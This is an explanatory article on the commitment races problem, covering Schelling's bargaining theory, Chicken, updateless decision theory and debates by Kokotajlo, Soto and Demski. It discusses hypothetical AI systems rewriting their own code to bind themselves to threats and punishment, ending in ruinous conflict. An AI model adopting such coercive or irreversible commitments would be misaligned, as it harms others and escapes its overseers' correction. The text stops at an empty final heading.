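# The Commitment Races Problem and the Dispute over Time Pressure

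## Commitment, threats and the games used in the debate

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, so they all commit earlier than is good for them together. This can cause a conflict that none of them wanted. An agent is anything that makes choices to reach its goals, such as a person, a government or a computer program. A commitment, in this debate, is a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later choices. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, set out the problem with future self-modifying AI systems in mind. Much of the argument has been about time pressure, the claimed incentive to commit before one has thought enough.

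The idea that an agent can gain by restricting its own options predates the debate over commitment races, and the standard examples come from economics.

### Why giving up options can help

An extra option never hurts someone who has only nature to deal with. A traveller who can cross a river by a safe bridge can simply ignore a second bridge full of cobras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that an extra option can hurt her when other people are choosing too, because they act on what they expect her to do, and that depends on the options she still has. The entry gives the example of the conquistador Cortez, who landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships where the Aztecs could see. His soldiers could no longer retreat, so they had every reason to fight hard. The Aztecs took the burning as a sign of well-founded confidence and withdrew into the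 hills.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which reappeared as chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, "not the book itself". He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw the idea in use.

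Schelling wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and his main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and suppose the seller would accept $16,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, and each knows that the other would give way rather than lose the deal, so these facts don't settle the price. Now the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him. At $17,000, for example, he would pay $22,000 in all. Once the seller sees the contract, the only choices left are to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gets the lowest price.

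The trick works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer cannot get out of it. A seller who can find the third party may offer them a modest sum to release the buyer, and then the haggling starts again. A secret commitment cannot influence the other side. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will retaliate automatically against any nuclear attack, but keeps it secret. The machine therefore deters nobody, and it destroys the world after an American officer orders an attack on his own authority.

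Schelling also asked what would happen if committing were easy, as in a culture where the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other party can only take it or leave it, and takes it. If the two bargain by letter, a signature binds the writer at once, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, which commits them to incompatible positions and prevents a sale.

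This is a small commitment race, and Schelling saw that it gives the bargainers conflicting incentives. A bargainer whom no letter can reach has an advantage if the other side knows it, because nobody can deter him by committing first. But each party must also consider that the other may have already signed, which is a reason to hold back. Schelling thought the pure case was rare in practice. People and nations have no simple, universal way of binding themselves, so the question is usually who can commit, by what means, and how convincingly.

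Threats need a slightly more complicated device, a conditional commitment such as "If you do this, I will do that", whose content depends on what the agent later learns. The encyclopedia's example is a landowner who wants his neighbour's plot and announces that he will build a stinking sewage plant next door unless the neighbour sells. The neighbour should ignore him, since the plant would hurt the landowner as well. But suppose the landowner first signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, which he can escape only if he can double the size of his lot. He will then build unless the neighbour sells, so the neighbour has a reason to sell.

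Someone who makes such a threat binds himself in the hope that it will work and he will never have to carry it out. Economists judge a choice ex ante by what the agent knew when he made it, and ex post by how things turned out. Signing the sewage contract may be sensible ex ante but ruinous ex post if the neighbour turns out to be stubborn. The landowner could protect himself with a more generous escape clause, but Schelling warned that any loophole the threatened party can see makes the threat less credible.

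### Chicken

Most of the later debate uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each must either Swerve or Dare, that is, keep going. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver whose choices label the rows, and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other Swerves | Other Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Dare** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

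An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff given what the other agent does. The best response is to Dare if the other driver Swerves, which yields 4 instead of 3, and to Swerve if the other driver Dares, which yields 1 instead of 0. So each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, and each would much rather be the one who Dares.

Usually a driver can only guess what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that the other Swerves. Daring then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, because a crash gives 0. Swerving has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Daring is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* > 1/2, or that the other is more likely than not to Swerve.

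A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Chicken has two equilibria without randomness, in which one driver Dares and the other Swerves. In a third, the mixed equilibrium, both choose at random. A driver will randomize only if both options have the same expected payoff, which happens at *p* = 1/2, so each Swerves half the time. All four cells of the table are then equally likely. Each driver gets (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2 on average, and they crash a quarter of the time. They would do better if both Swerved, getting 3 each, but that is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain 1 by switching to Dare.

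Suppose one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. The other must now choose between 1 and 0, and Swerves. The driver without a wheel gets 4, twice the mixed-equilibrium payoff, and the other gets 1, half of it. Their combined payoff rises from 4 to 5 because nobody crashes. A single visible commitment therefore wastes nothing in this game, but if both drivers throw out their wheels before either has seen the other do it, both get 0.

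With the same payoffs, a commitment can be right ex ante and wrong ex post. A driver who thinks the other will Swerve with probability 0.8 expects 3.2 from Daring and 2.6 from Swerving, so throwing out the wheel is the better bet. If the other driver turns out to have thrown out the wheel too, the first driver gets 0 but would have got 1 by Swerving.

Chicken also allows a conditional commitment that benefits both drivers. Suppose one driver can bind himself to match whatever the other does, and the other knows it. The other driver then gets 3 if he Swerves and 0 if he Dares, so he Swerves and each gets 3. Schelling analysed a similar commitment in a related game and observed that it is both a threat and a promise. Carrying out either one goes against the committed player's interest at that moment. Here he must crash into a driver who Dares, and must pass up the 4 he could take from a driver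 who Swerves. He must also see the other's choice in time to match it, which would be difficult in a speeding car.

### The ultimatum game

In the one-round ultimatum game, one player demands a share of a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects the demand. Rejection leaves both with nothing. If they deal in whole dollars, the best response to a demand for $9 is to accept, because $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who expects a best response will demand $9. Every bargain in Schelling's "cross my heart" culture ends this way, with one side making a final offer and the other taking what is left.

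The responder can gain the advantage by committing first. If she visibly binds herself to refuse any demand above $5, the proposer does best to demand exactly $5, and if she sets the limit at $1, he does best to demand $1. Either player can collect nearly the whole sum if the other has to take their commitment as given. But if the proposer has bound himself to demand $9 and the responder, unknown to him, has bound herself to refuse any demand above $5, neither gets anything.

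### Prediction, logical time and updateless agents

In the examples so far, one party learns of the other's commitment by seeing or hearing of it. The agents considered in the debate about commitment races may not need such a signal, because one agent can sometimes work out in advance what another will do.

Suppose two people each send a computer program to play Chicken for them, and each program can read the other's source code. One program can run a copy of the other, find that it Dares, and Swerve in response, although the other has not yet moved or sent any message. Influence through prediction or simulation, with no signal between the parties, is called "acausal". *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a post about such games, points out that if each program starts by running the other, each run starts another run inside it, and neither program ever finishes. A program can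 sometimes avoid this regress by searching for a proof about the other's behaviour instead of running it. The post's example is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate and otherwise refuses. Two FairBots can each prove that the other will cooperate, so both do. Prediction also doesn't require a full copy. *notes on can you control the past* distinguishes a person in full detail from the person's decision algorithm, "a much smaller fragment", which may be all that the predictor has to get right.

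Prediction complicates the question of who moves first, so writers in the debate speak of logical time. Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, introduces the idea with a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays the game forward in her head, loses, and leaves the bishop alone. Her real game is logically later than the imagined one because it depends on how the imagined one went. One decision is earlier in logical time than another if the other takes account of it, regardless of which happens first. Suppose a driver will throw out her wheel on Tuesday, and her opponent foresees this on Monday and immediately decides to Swerve. He decides first, but her decision is earlier in logical time because his takes account of it, and she gets the payoff of 4. Two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later, though Demski remarks that in Chicken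 there is a sense in which one wants to be earlier. He offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition and leaves open whether it can loop, with each of two decisions coming after the other.

An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best from its earlier beliefs, even after it has learned more. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best plan as the mapping from observations to actions that the agent's prior beliefs rate highest. The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss,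 planning to pay is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $100. Most agents would then refuse, though they would gladly have bound themselves to pay before the toss. An updateless agent pays without needing to bind itself first.

In Chicken, an updateless agent's refusal to revise its plan can help it or lead to disaster. Suppose an agent initially believes that nine in ten opponents will predict its plan and then commit to whatever is best for them, while the tenth will Dare regardless. If it plans to Swerve on learning that its opponent has committed to Dare, all ten will Dare and it will get 1 every time. If it plans to Dare whatever it learns, nine will Swerve and it will average 3.6. An updateless agent therefore plans to Dare, and does so even after discovering that it has met the tenth opponent, when an ordinary agent would Swerve to avoid a crash.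 Whether sticking to the plan works out well depends on how good the agent's beliefs were when it made the plan, and an agent that has thought only briefly may have poor ones.

More thought would improve those beliefs. But if thinking also shows an agent what others have committed to, the agent may lose its bargaining position. Kokotajlo concluded that agents whose reasoning others can observe are under constant pressure to commit before thinking longer. Participants in the debate disagree about whether that pressure exists and, if it does, whether it makes the commitment races problem unsolvable or agents can bind themselves early in some way that avoids the crash.

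## The argument that agents will race to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists" in a narrow sense. They choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. If a blackmailer forces such an agent to choose between paying and suffering harm, it picks the better outcome, even though the blackmailer created the choice on purpose. Kokotajlo admits that the definition is fuzzy. He wanted to rule out a looser sense in which everyone is a consequentialist, since even someone who obeys the moral law could call obeying it one of the consequences she wants.

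### Why each agent wants to commit first

Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as both "bullies" and "cowards". They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are cowards because they adapt to the incentives others set, so they give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse for them. An agent that visibly commits before another consequentialist does can therefore set the incentives the other will follow, like a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel.

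Each agent would like to be in that position but also has a reason to wait, since more thought might reveal that a tempting commitment is dangerous. An agent on its own would keep thinking for as long as the extra thought was worth the effort. When other agents may be learning about it, waiting also carries the risk that they will commit before it can influence them. All of them therefore stop thinking sooner than they otherwise would. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, described this as a trade-off between committing quickly and thinking carefully, which "may result in arbitrarily bad outcomes".

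The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar weakness in 1984. He imagined people who never knowingly act against their own interests and who can see one another's dispositions. Anyone who became a "threat-fulfiller", a person who always carries out his threats, could demand the largest share of whatever the group produced. In Parfit's example, a threat-fulfiller with a bomb enslaves the only other person on a desert island. The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", a response that anticipates the reply that rational agents refuse those who commit first. The bomber later forgets that the other man now ignores threats, and threatens to blow up the island unless he hands over a coconut. The man refuses, and both die.

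Reputation normally discourages both bullying and giving in to it. Kokotajlo notes that even a consequentialist won't give a bully its lunch money if that would invite much more bullying later. He thinks this protection can fail when the stakes are high or reputation matters little. He also cites the folk theorem, which shows that when the same players repeat a game indefinitely and care enough about the future, a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Suppose two people divide $10 every day, and both expect the first to refuse all further deals if the second ever turns down $2. The second then does best to accept $2 each day. If the expectations were reversed, the first would do best to accept $2.

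When a reader asked how the theorem supported his argument, Kokotajlo answered that he hadn't meant it as a proof. He meant that repetition allows both lopsided divisions, and an agent that credibly commits first may be able to choose the one it prefers. Repetition therefore guarantees neither a fair result nor a race.

### What "first" means

An agent commits first if the other agent's decision takes account of its commitment, regardless of which agent acts earlier by the clock. Logical time orders decisions in the same way. In Kokotajlo's account, agents learn about each other and make choices on their own separate timelines, and a consequentialist's choices at any point are "cravenly submissive to the commitments they've learned about" by then.

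Suppose one AI binds itself in 2040 to demand $9 whenever it divides $10. In 2050 another AI, which has never heard of the first, binds itself to refuse any demand above $5. When they meet in 2060, the first AI's ten-year lead doesn't help it, and neither gets any money. If the second AI had learned of the demand in 2049, it would have made an exception and accepted $1. Two agents can both be first in the sense that each commits before learning what the other has done. They can therefore end up like two drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels, even if they commit years apart.

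Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either stopping the game or passing. Suppose Ann moves first. She can stop immediately, taking $4 and leaving Bob $1. If she passes, the money doubles, and Bob can take $8 and leave her $2. If he passes too, Ann can take $16 and leave him $4. If she passes again, Bob has the last turn and can take $32 and leave her $8. If he passes, Ann gets $64 and he gets $16.

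On that last turn Bob would rather have $32 than $16, so he would stop. Ann can foresee this, so on the turn before she would take $16 rather than end up with $8. Bob can foresee that too, so he would stop a turn earlier and take $8. Ann therefore stops on the first turn, and they share $5 when they could have shared $80. In Kokotajlo's comparison, passing corresponds to learning more and stopping corresponds to committing. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing a little earlier than the others.

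The comparison works well for the temptation to act first but less well for the crash, because Ann always knows whether Bob has already stopped. Agents in a commitment race may have to decide without knowing whether anyone else has committed. Suppose two agents must each either commit now or keep thinking, and the payoffs are those of Chicken, with committing as Daring. As in that game, committing is better only if the other agent is more likely than not to be still thinking, so an agent that expects the other to have committed already does better to wait.

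Kokotajlo's premises make early commitment attractive to an agent that expects the others to be still undecided and willing to yield. They don't make it the best choice regardless of what the others do. Two agents can each expect this of the other, and then both commit.

### Two AIs with different standards of fairness

An agent may also commit early to protect itself. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and commitment races, then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One AI counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and end up "locked into all-out war", although neither meant to exploit anybody.

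The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are rules for choosing among agreements that would benefit two parties. Both measure each party's gain relative to the disagreement point, which is what each gets if the talks fail. The Nash solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks the agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, with that fraction as large as possible.

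*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining rules. Both are impartial, and neither leaves room to make one party better off without making the other worse off. They differ on two other principles. Removing an option that nobody would have chosen can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but not the Nash solution. Adding options can make someone worse off under Nash but not under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Both principles sound reasonable, so a careful thinker could settle on either rule.

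Kokotajlo gives no figures for his example, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose A and B each get 0 if they fail to agree. If A gets a payoff of *u*<sub>A</sub>, between 0 and 1, the most that B can get is

*u*<sub>B</sub> = 1 − *u*<sub>A</sub>².

The Nash solution maximises the product *u*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *u*<sub>A</sub>²). Its derivative, 1 − 3*u*<sub>A</sub>², equals zero when *u*<sub>A</sub> = 1/√3, or about 0.577, which leaves 2/3 for B. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 1 for both, so their payoffs are equal. Solving *u* = 1 − *u*² gives (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618 each.

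| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Suppose A insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 0.618 and B insists on its Nash share of 0.667. No agreement can satisfy both, because if A gets 0.618, at most 0.618 is left for B. A could resolve this by giving up 0.041, or B could by giving up 0.049. Because neither does, both end up with 0, or with less than 0 if they also punish each other as Kokotajlo's AIs would.

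Whether the AIs clash depends on which one holds which standard. If A believed in Nash and B in Kalai-Smorodinsky, A would ask for 0.577 and B for 0.618, and both demands could be met with something left over. If each AI picked its standard by coin toss, they would clash one time in four. Self-interest could make a clash more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that people's self-serving judgements about fairness are known to impede negotiation, and that models trained on human data can show human biases. But the AIs in Kokotajlo's example chose their standards long before they met, and self-interest would have had less influence on that choice if they couldn't tell which standard would favour them.

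*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two bargaining solutions to show that cooperation can fail even when all agents know each other's payoffs, because what one agent considers fair can look like exploitation to the other.

Stastny and colleagues produced failures of this kind in experiments with small learning agents. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between two options and get nothing in any round where their choices differ. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays them 2 each. An agent that cares about the total prefers the first, while an agent that dislikes inequality prefers the second. The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. Pairs with different standards did far worse than pairs that shared one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents typically cooperated.

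A more complicated game, in which agents move around a grid to collect coins, came closer to Kokotajlo's story. Some agents mistook a partner's moves for cheating and punished the partner, which was following its own impartial standard. The experiments show that agents can come into conflict over fairness without greed or secrecy. But these agents were simple and had fixed rules, so the experiments can't show whether more capable ones would resolve the dispute by talking.

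The researchers also built agents that could switch between standards. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But when a flexible agent met a rigid one, it followed the rigid agent's standard. Being rigid therefore has the same advantage as having no steering wheel in Chicken, and the same danger if the other agent is rigid too.

Kokotajlo says that the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he doesn't say that such commitments are the default outcome. He labelled the post "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and ended it by saying he wasn't certain that the problem was a big one. He also worries about AI systems that share human values, because they could still get into ruinous fights with agents that have other values. If that happened, he writes, people would wish they had instead built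 a "paperclip maximizer", the field's standard example of an AI with a worthless goal. In a note dated September 2020, he added that he had come to see the problem as one of the most important things to think about.

### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that if human readers can see the war coming, surely an advanced AI could see it too and find a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agent may have to choose before it is wise enough to do this. It will weigh the advantage of committing early against the value of further thought, and that advantage will push it to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. Even an AI wiser overall than people could make a mistake that nobody has anticipated.

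This explains how an intelligent agent could be stuck with a foolish commitment, provided it could bind itself while it was still foolish. The post gives two examples of people who lacked that ability. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to it. An AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to make such commitments permanent.

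The reply is weaker against an agent that knows it is still foolish. It might expect others to be just as hasty and hold back to avoid a crash. Or it might make a commitment that leaves the details to its later, wiser self. When a commenter suggested something like this, Kokotajlo thought it was pretty good, but warned that it might have undiscovered flaws and that someone would still have to make sure the AI followed it.

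Another objection is that threats, surrender to threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society today, so they may be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt this. The first is that an AI could bind itself more easily than a person can. It could adopt a policy like "grim trigger", which punishes a single offence forever, just by altering its code. People can't do that at will. Even Inigo Montoya, a fictional swordsman, devoted his life to revenge only because his father was murdered. Kokotajlo also expects that AI systems will find it easier to convince others that they are bound, especially when the others can predict or simulate them.

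Schelling thought pure races were rare among people because people lack an easy way to commit. AI systems may have one, which is a good reason not to rely on the human record. But an AI wouldn't necessarily use the ability freely. An agent that can't go back on its word has more reason to be careful about giving it than a person who can break an oath he regrets and accept the damage to his reputation.

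Kokotajlo also suggests that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than human ones, and that AI systems may be less deterred from giving in to threats by concern for their reputation. A single threat could be so devastating that the victim gives in regardless of the effect on its reputation. An AI may also not believe that there are other powerful agents around it who would exploit any weakness it showed.

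A commenter questioned how much bargaining tricks would matter between agents of very different strength. A victim won't concede more than it would lose if the threat were carried out, so a weak agent can't extort much, and a strong one can often get what it wants without threats. Threats would then matter mainly between agents of nearly equal strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them. Kokotajlo accepted that power on Earth might become so unequal that this sort of bargaining wouldn't matter much, but he maintained that agents able to commit would still face a general pressure to do so too early. His argument is therefore strongest where several agents can seriously harm one another and none can overpower the rest.

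Finally, Kokotajlo points out that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no government to stop them. He wants AI systems to be less prone to this than people are.

It isn't clear that AI systems would be as peaceful as people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that competitive training could select for traits such as vengefulness and spite, particularly if developers reward agents for doing better than others. It also describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which AI agents played a repeated cooperation game and passed successful strategies on to later generations. Agents based on Claude cooperated around 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, and those based on Gemini were often below 60 per cent. These are old models, and the experiment measured cooperation rather than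 threats. Still, systems with similar abilities behaved very differently, so it is risky to assume that AI systems in general will be peaceful.

The last objection Kokotajlo answers is that an AI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would also accept many other silly arguments for acting before it's too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He replies only that he hopes so but wouldn't count on it, and that it may be worth looking for other arguments of this form that could mislead an AI.

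The objection applies to agents that hurry for no good reason, but it leaves open whether agents in a commitment race have a good one. A shopper who believes every "today only" sign is making a mistake, because the same price will usually be available tomorrow. But a driver who throws out her steering wheel in front of an opponent who will yield benefits from hurrying, because she gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. An AI could recognize every false deadline and still accept Kokotajlo's argument, if its beliefs about the other agents made committing early the better choice.

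### Knowledge and bargaining power

One commenter argued that Kokotajlo had overlooked what an agent loses by giving up options in an uncertain world. A consequentialist can recognise the limits of its own predictions and accept less now to stay flexible later. An agent that is much better at predicting where its commitments will lead can bind itself at less risk, which gives it an advantage over agents that must stay flexible because they know less. On this view, the race depends on knowledge and understanding rather than time, and the more powerful agents will usually win it.

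Kokotajlo replied that he had already taken this trade-off into account. An agent risks making a foolish decision if it commits early, but may lack a commitment it needs if it waits. He regarded the race as a collective action problem. He agreed that knowledge matters as well as time, but denied that knowing more always makes an agent more powerful. An ignorant agent might commit to going to war unless others accept a plan that benefits it. A better-informed agent will go along with the plan if it can foresee this commitment and is the kind that yields.

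The ultimatum game shows how knowledge can be a disadvantage. Suppose an ignorant proposer has bound himself to demand $9 of the $10, and a well-informed responder finds out. Her knowledge now helps her, because she can accept $1 instead of getting nothing. It hurts her only if he demanded $9 because he expected her to learn of the demand and give in. If he had expected her to remain unaware of it and refuse any demand above $5, he would have done better to ask for $5. Her knowledge then leaves her with $1 instead of $5, because he can rely on her to foresee his demand and yield to it.

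## Why thinking longer may weaken an agent's position

The responder who had to settle for $1 lost out because the proposer could rely on her to learn of his demand. He would have had the same advantage if nobody had told her, as long as she could work out that he would demand $9 and he could foresee that she would work it out. Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in February 2024. On his account, the pressure to commit early comes from what further thought may reveal, so it exists even when there is no deadline.

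### A coin toss and a digit of pi

Soto starts from counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about a coin toss. On heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450. Once the agent sees heads, it knows that it can no longer win the $1,000. But an agent that would refuse to pay for that reason doesn't get the prize on tails.

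The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability *q*, planning to pay is worth 500*q* − 50 dollars and planning to refuse is worth 500(1 − *q*) dollars, so paying is the better plan when *q* is above 0.55. Soto notes that any better-than-chance prediction can create the problem, which is true if the prize is large enough compared with the payment.

A mathematical fact can take the place of the coin. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd and rewards willing payers with $1,000 if it is even. An agent that has no idea which it is should again expect to gain $450 on average from a plan to pay. But this agent can calculate the digit. If it does so before deciding, it will refuse whenever the digit is odd, and a predictor that foresees this will pay it nothing when the digit is even. The agent therefore has a reason not to do the calculation,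 or at least not to let the result affect whether it pays.

The agent may also have a reason to calculate the digit. Suppose a television quiz offers $1,000 for saying correctly whether the digit is odd or even. A guess is worth $500 on average, so knowing the answer adds $500, which is more than the $450 at stake in the other game. An agent that foresaw both games could get both sums by binding itself to pay the predictor and then calculating the digit for the quiz. Soto argues that an agent usually can't foresee which situations it will face or what a given piece of information will affect, so it must decide which information to act on before it knows how that information will be useful.

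Learning more can also prevent some cooperative agreements. Two farmers can agree to share their losses from hail while neither knows whose field the storm will hit. Once they know, the farmer whose field is safe has no reason to sign. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to agreements about the world after artificial general intelligence. Some deals that would benefit everyone depend on shared uncertainty, so the parties would have to make them before they had time to reflect seriously.

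### The trade-off in Chicken

An agent playing Chicken can always avoid a crash if it learns what the other driver will do and chooses the best response. Soto argues that this gives the other driver power over the agent's choice. If the other driver knows that the agent will Swerve once it learns he has committed to Dare, he can safely make that commitment, even if he would otherwise have been too cautious.

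Whether the agent should hold firm instead depends on which opponents it expects to meet. Planning to Dare was clearly better when nine in ten opponents would predict the plan and give way, but it can be better even when far fewer would. If a fraction *r* of opponents would give way and the rest would Dare regardless, always Daring earns 4*r* on average, while always giving the best response earns 1. Daring is therefore better if *r* is above 1/4. If *r* is 0.3, for example, the agent expects to crash seven times out of ten, but planning to Dare still earns 1.2 on average instead of 1.

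Two agents that both reason this way will crash into each other. Soto says this happens only if both are willing to take such gambles and think their opponents are likely enough to give way. He isn't sure how common such beliefs are, but he worries that an agent might notice the race very early, when it could still hold wild opinions about important matters.

Soto argues that merely thinking about an opponent can have the same effect as observing it. Guessing what another agent will do amounts to running a very coarse simulation of it, and even general reasoning about its incentives gives some evidence of what it will choose.

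Suppose an agent first thinks the other driver will Swerve with probability 0.6. Daring is then worth 2.4 and Swerving 2.2, so it would Dare. It then considers that the other driver has just as much to gain from firmness, and lowers its estimate to 0.4. Daring is now worth 1.6 and Swerving 1.8, so it would Swerve, even though nobody has moved or sent a message. But if the other driver could foresee this reasoning, he could Dare without much risk. An agent that suspects further thinking would lead it to Swerve may therefore commit to Daring before it thinks any further.

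Thinking longer does the agent no harm if its opponent can't predict the result, and it may prevent a crash. A commenter on Soto's post suggested that agents could make themselves hard to predict, for instance by letting a quantum random source decide at the last moment. An opponent then couldn't rely on the agent to Swerve, but the agent also couldn't deter anyone, since a commitment works only if the other side can see it.

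Making a choice that the other player must take as given is an advantage only in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, whoever can predict the opponent's move wins. In games like Chicken and the ultimatum game, thinking longer is a liability because a player who learns of a tough commitment does best to yield to it.

### The race to the least informed decision

Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), on updateless decision theory (UDT), had already described what happens when two updateless agents meet. An updateless agent has an advantage over an opponent that adapts, because the opponent has to take the agent's plan as given. Two updateless agents both want this advantage, so each tries to settle its plan before looking at any information, so that the other must react to it. Each also wants to know how the other would react, but finding out would require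 the information it is trying to do without. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". It is like trying to coordinate by writing decisions on slips of paper simultaneously, without peeking.

Demski also points out that the decision gets harder as the time for making it gets shorter. A plan has to cover everything the agent might later observe. With two possible actions and ten possible observations, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, plans. The agent has to compare them with little thought, and in a simple enough way for others to predict the result. He thinks two people choosing plans early are no more able to coordinate than two people choosing actions late.

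An agent can reduce the danger by choosing a plan that lets it decide later. Demski proposed something similar in 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, in which the agent thinks briefly and then picks a plan for using whatever it works out afterwards. By 2019 he was less satisfied with this, because the plan is only as good as the brief thinking behind it. Logical induction, the best theory he knew of for estimating whether unproved mathematical statements are true, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early estimates. To avoid rushing into a bad plan, the agent would at least have to know how poor its beliefs still were.

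Ignorance also makes it harder for agents to settle on compatible plans. Game theorists usually explain how players reach an equilibrium by supposing that they learn from repeated play, real or imagined. An agent that decides before learning anything can't learn this way. Some moral philosophers ask what rules people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Demski objects that agents with different starting beliefs would each be behind a different veil, and none could check whether the others' veils matched its own. Kokotajlo's two AIs with incompatible standards of fairness are in this position.

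Two commenters on Demski's post discussed a case in which the better reasoner loses. One had proposed a program that Swerves in Chicken unless it can prove that its opponent will Swerve. The other asked what a person should do against this program if it had enough computing power to simulate the person's decision. The person should Dare, because the program will then find no proof that the person will Swerve. It will Swerve and get 1, while the person gets 4. The program's proposer agreed that it would lose.

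### Why an agent can't simply learn everything first

Soto argues that an agent can't escape the problem by learning all it can and then ignoring whatever would weaken its position, because it still has to decide whether to ignore it. Suppose the agent learns that its opponent has committed to Dare, and only then considers whether to use this knowledge. Using it yields 1 and ignoring it yields 0, so the agent will use it, and an opponent who foresees this can exploit the agent. The agent could instead resolve beforehand to ignore such knowledge, but that is itself an early commitment, and the agent would have to judge whether it was wise without the knowledge in question.

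Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on decision theory since the 2000s, objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they respond to each discovery in the way their earlier selves would have wanted. Such an agent can calculate the digit of pi, find that it is odd and pay the $100 anyway. Soto agreed, and admitted that describing updateless agents as scared to learn was a caricature. He meant that an agent has to decide in advance which discoveries may change its actions. If it allows more of them to, it will respond correctly more often, but others will have more opportunities to exploit it. He sees no rule for striking this balance that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may strike it differently and clash.

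Another commenter suggested that agents should always act on the results of their own reasoning but stick to their earlier plans when they observe something new. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent would do badly in the pi version of counterfactual mugging, but doubted that it would face many such games. In 2019 Demski had leaned the same way, though he was uncomfortable about treating reasoning and observation so differently.

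Soto doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between them, and thought the arrangement would be stable only if everyone kept to it. Agents that always act on their conclusions can think safely among themselves, but they will yield to any agent that commits before reaching a conclusion. If enough agents expect others to think freely, some may find it worthwhile to stop thinking early. This is a weakness in the proposal, but it matters only if such agents exist and can tell whom they are dealing with.

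The trade-off may also be mild in practice. Soto mentions unpublished work by a researcher known as Diffractor, which suggests updateless plans can be fairly easy to compute and can do well in the long run. The result assumes there is little information that would harm the agent to learn. Nobody has shown whether bargaining between advanced AI systems would meet this condition.

### Agents that think alike

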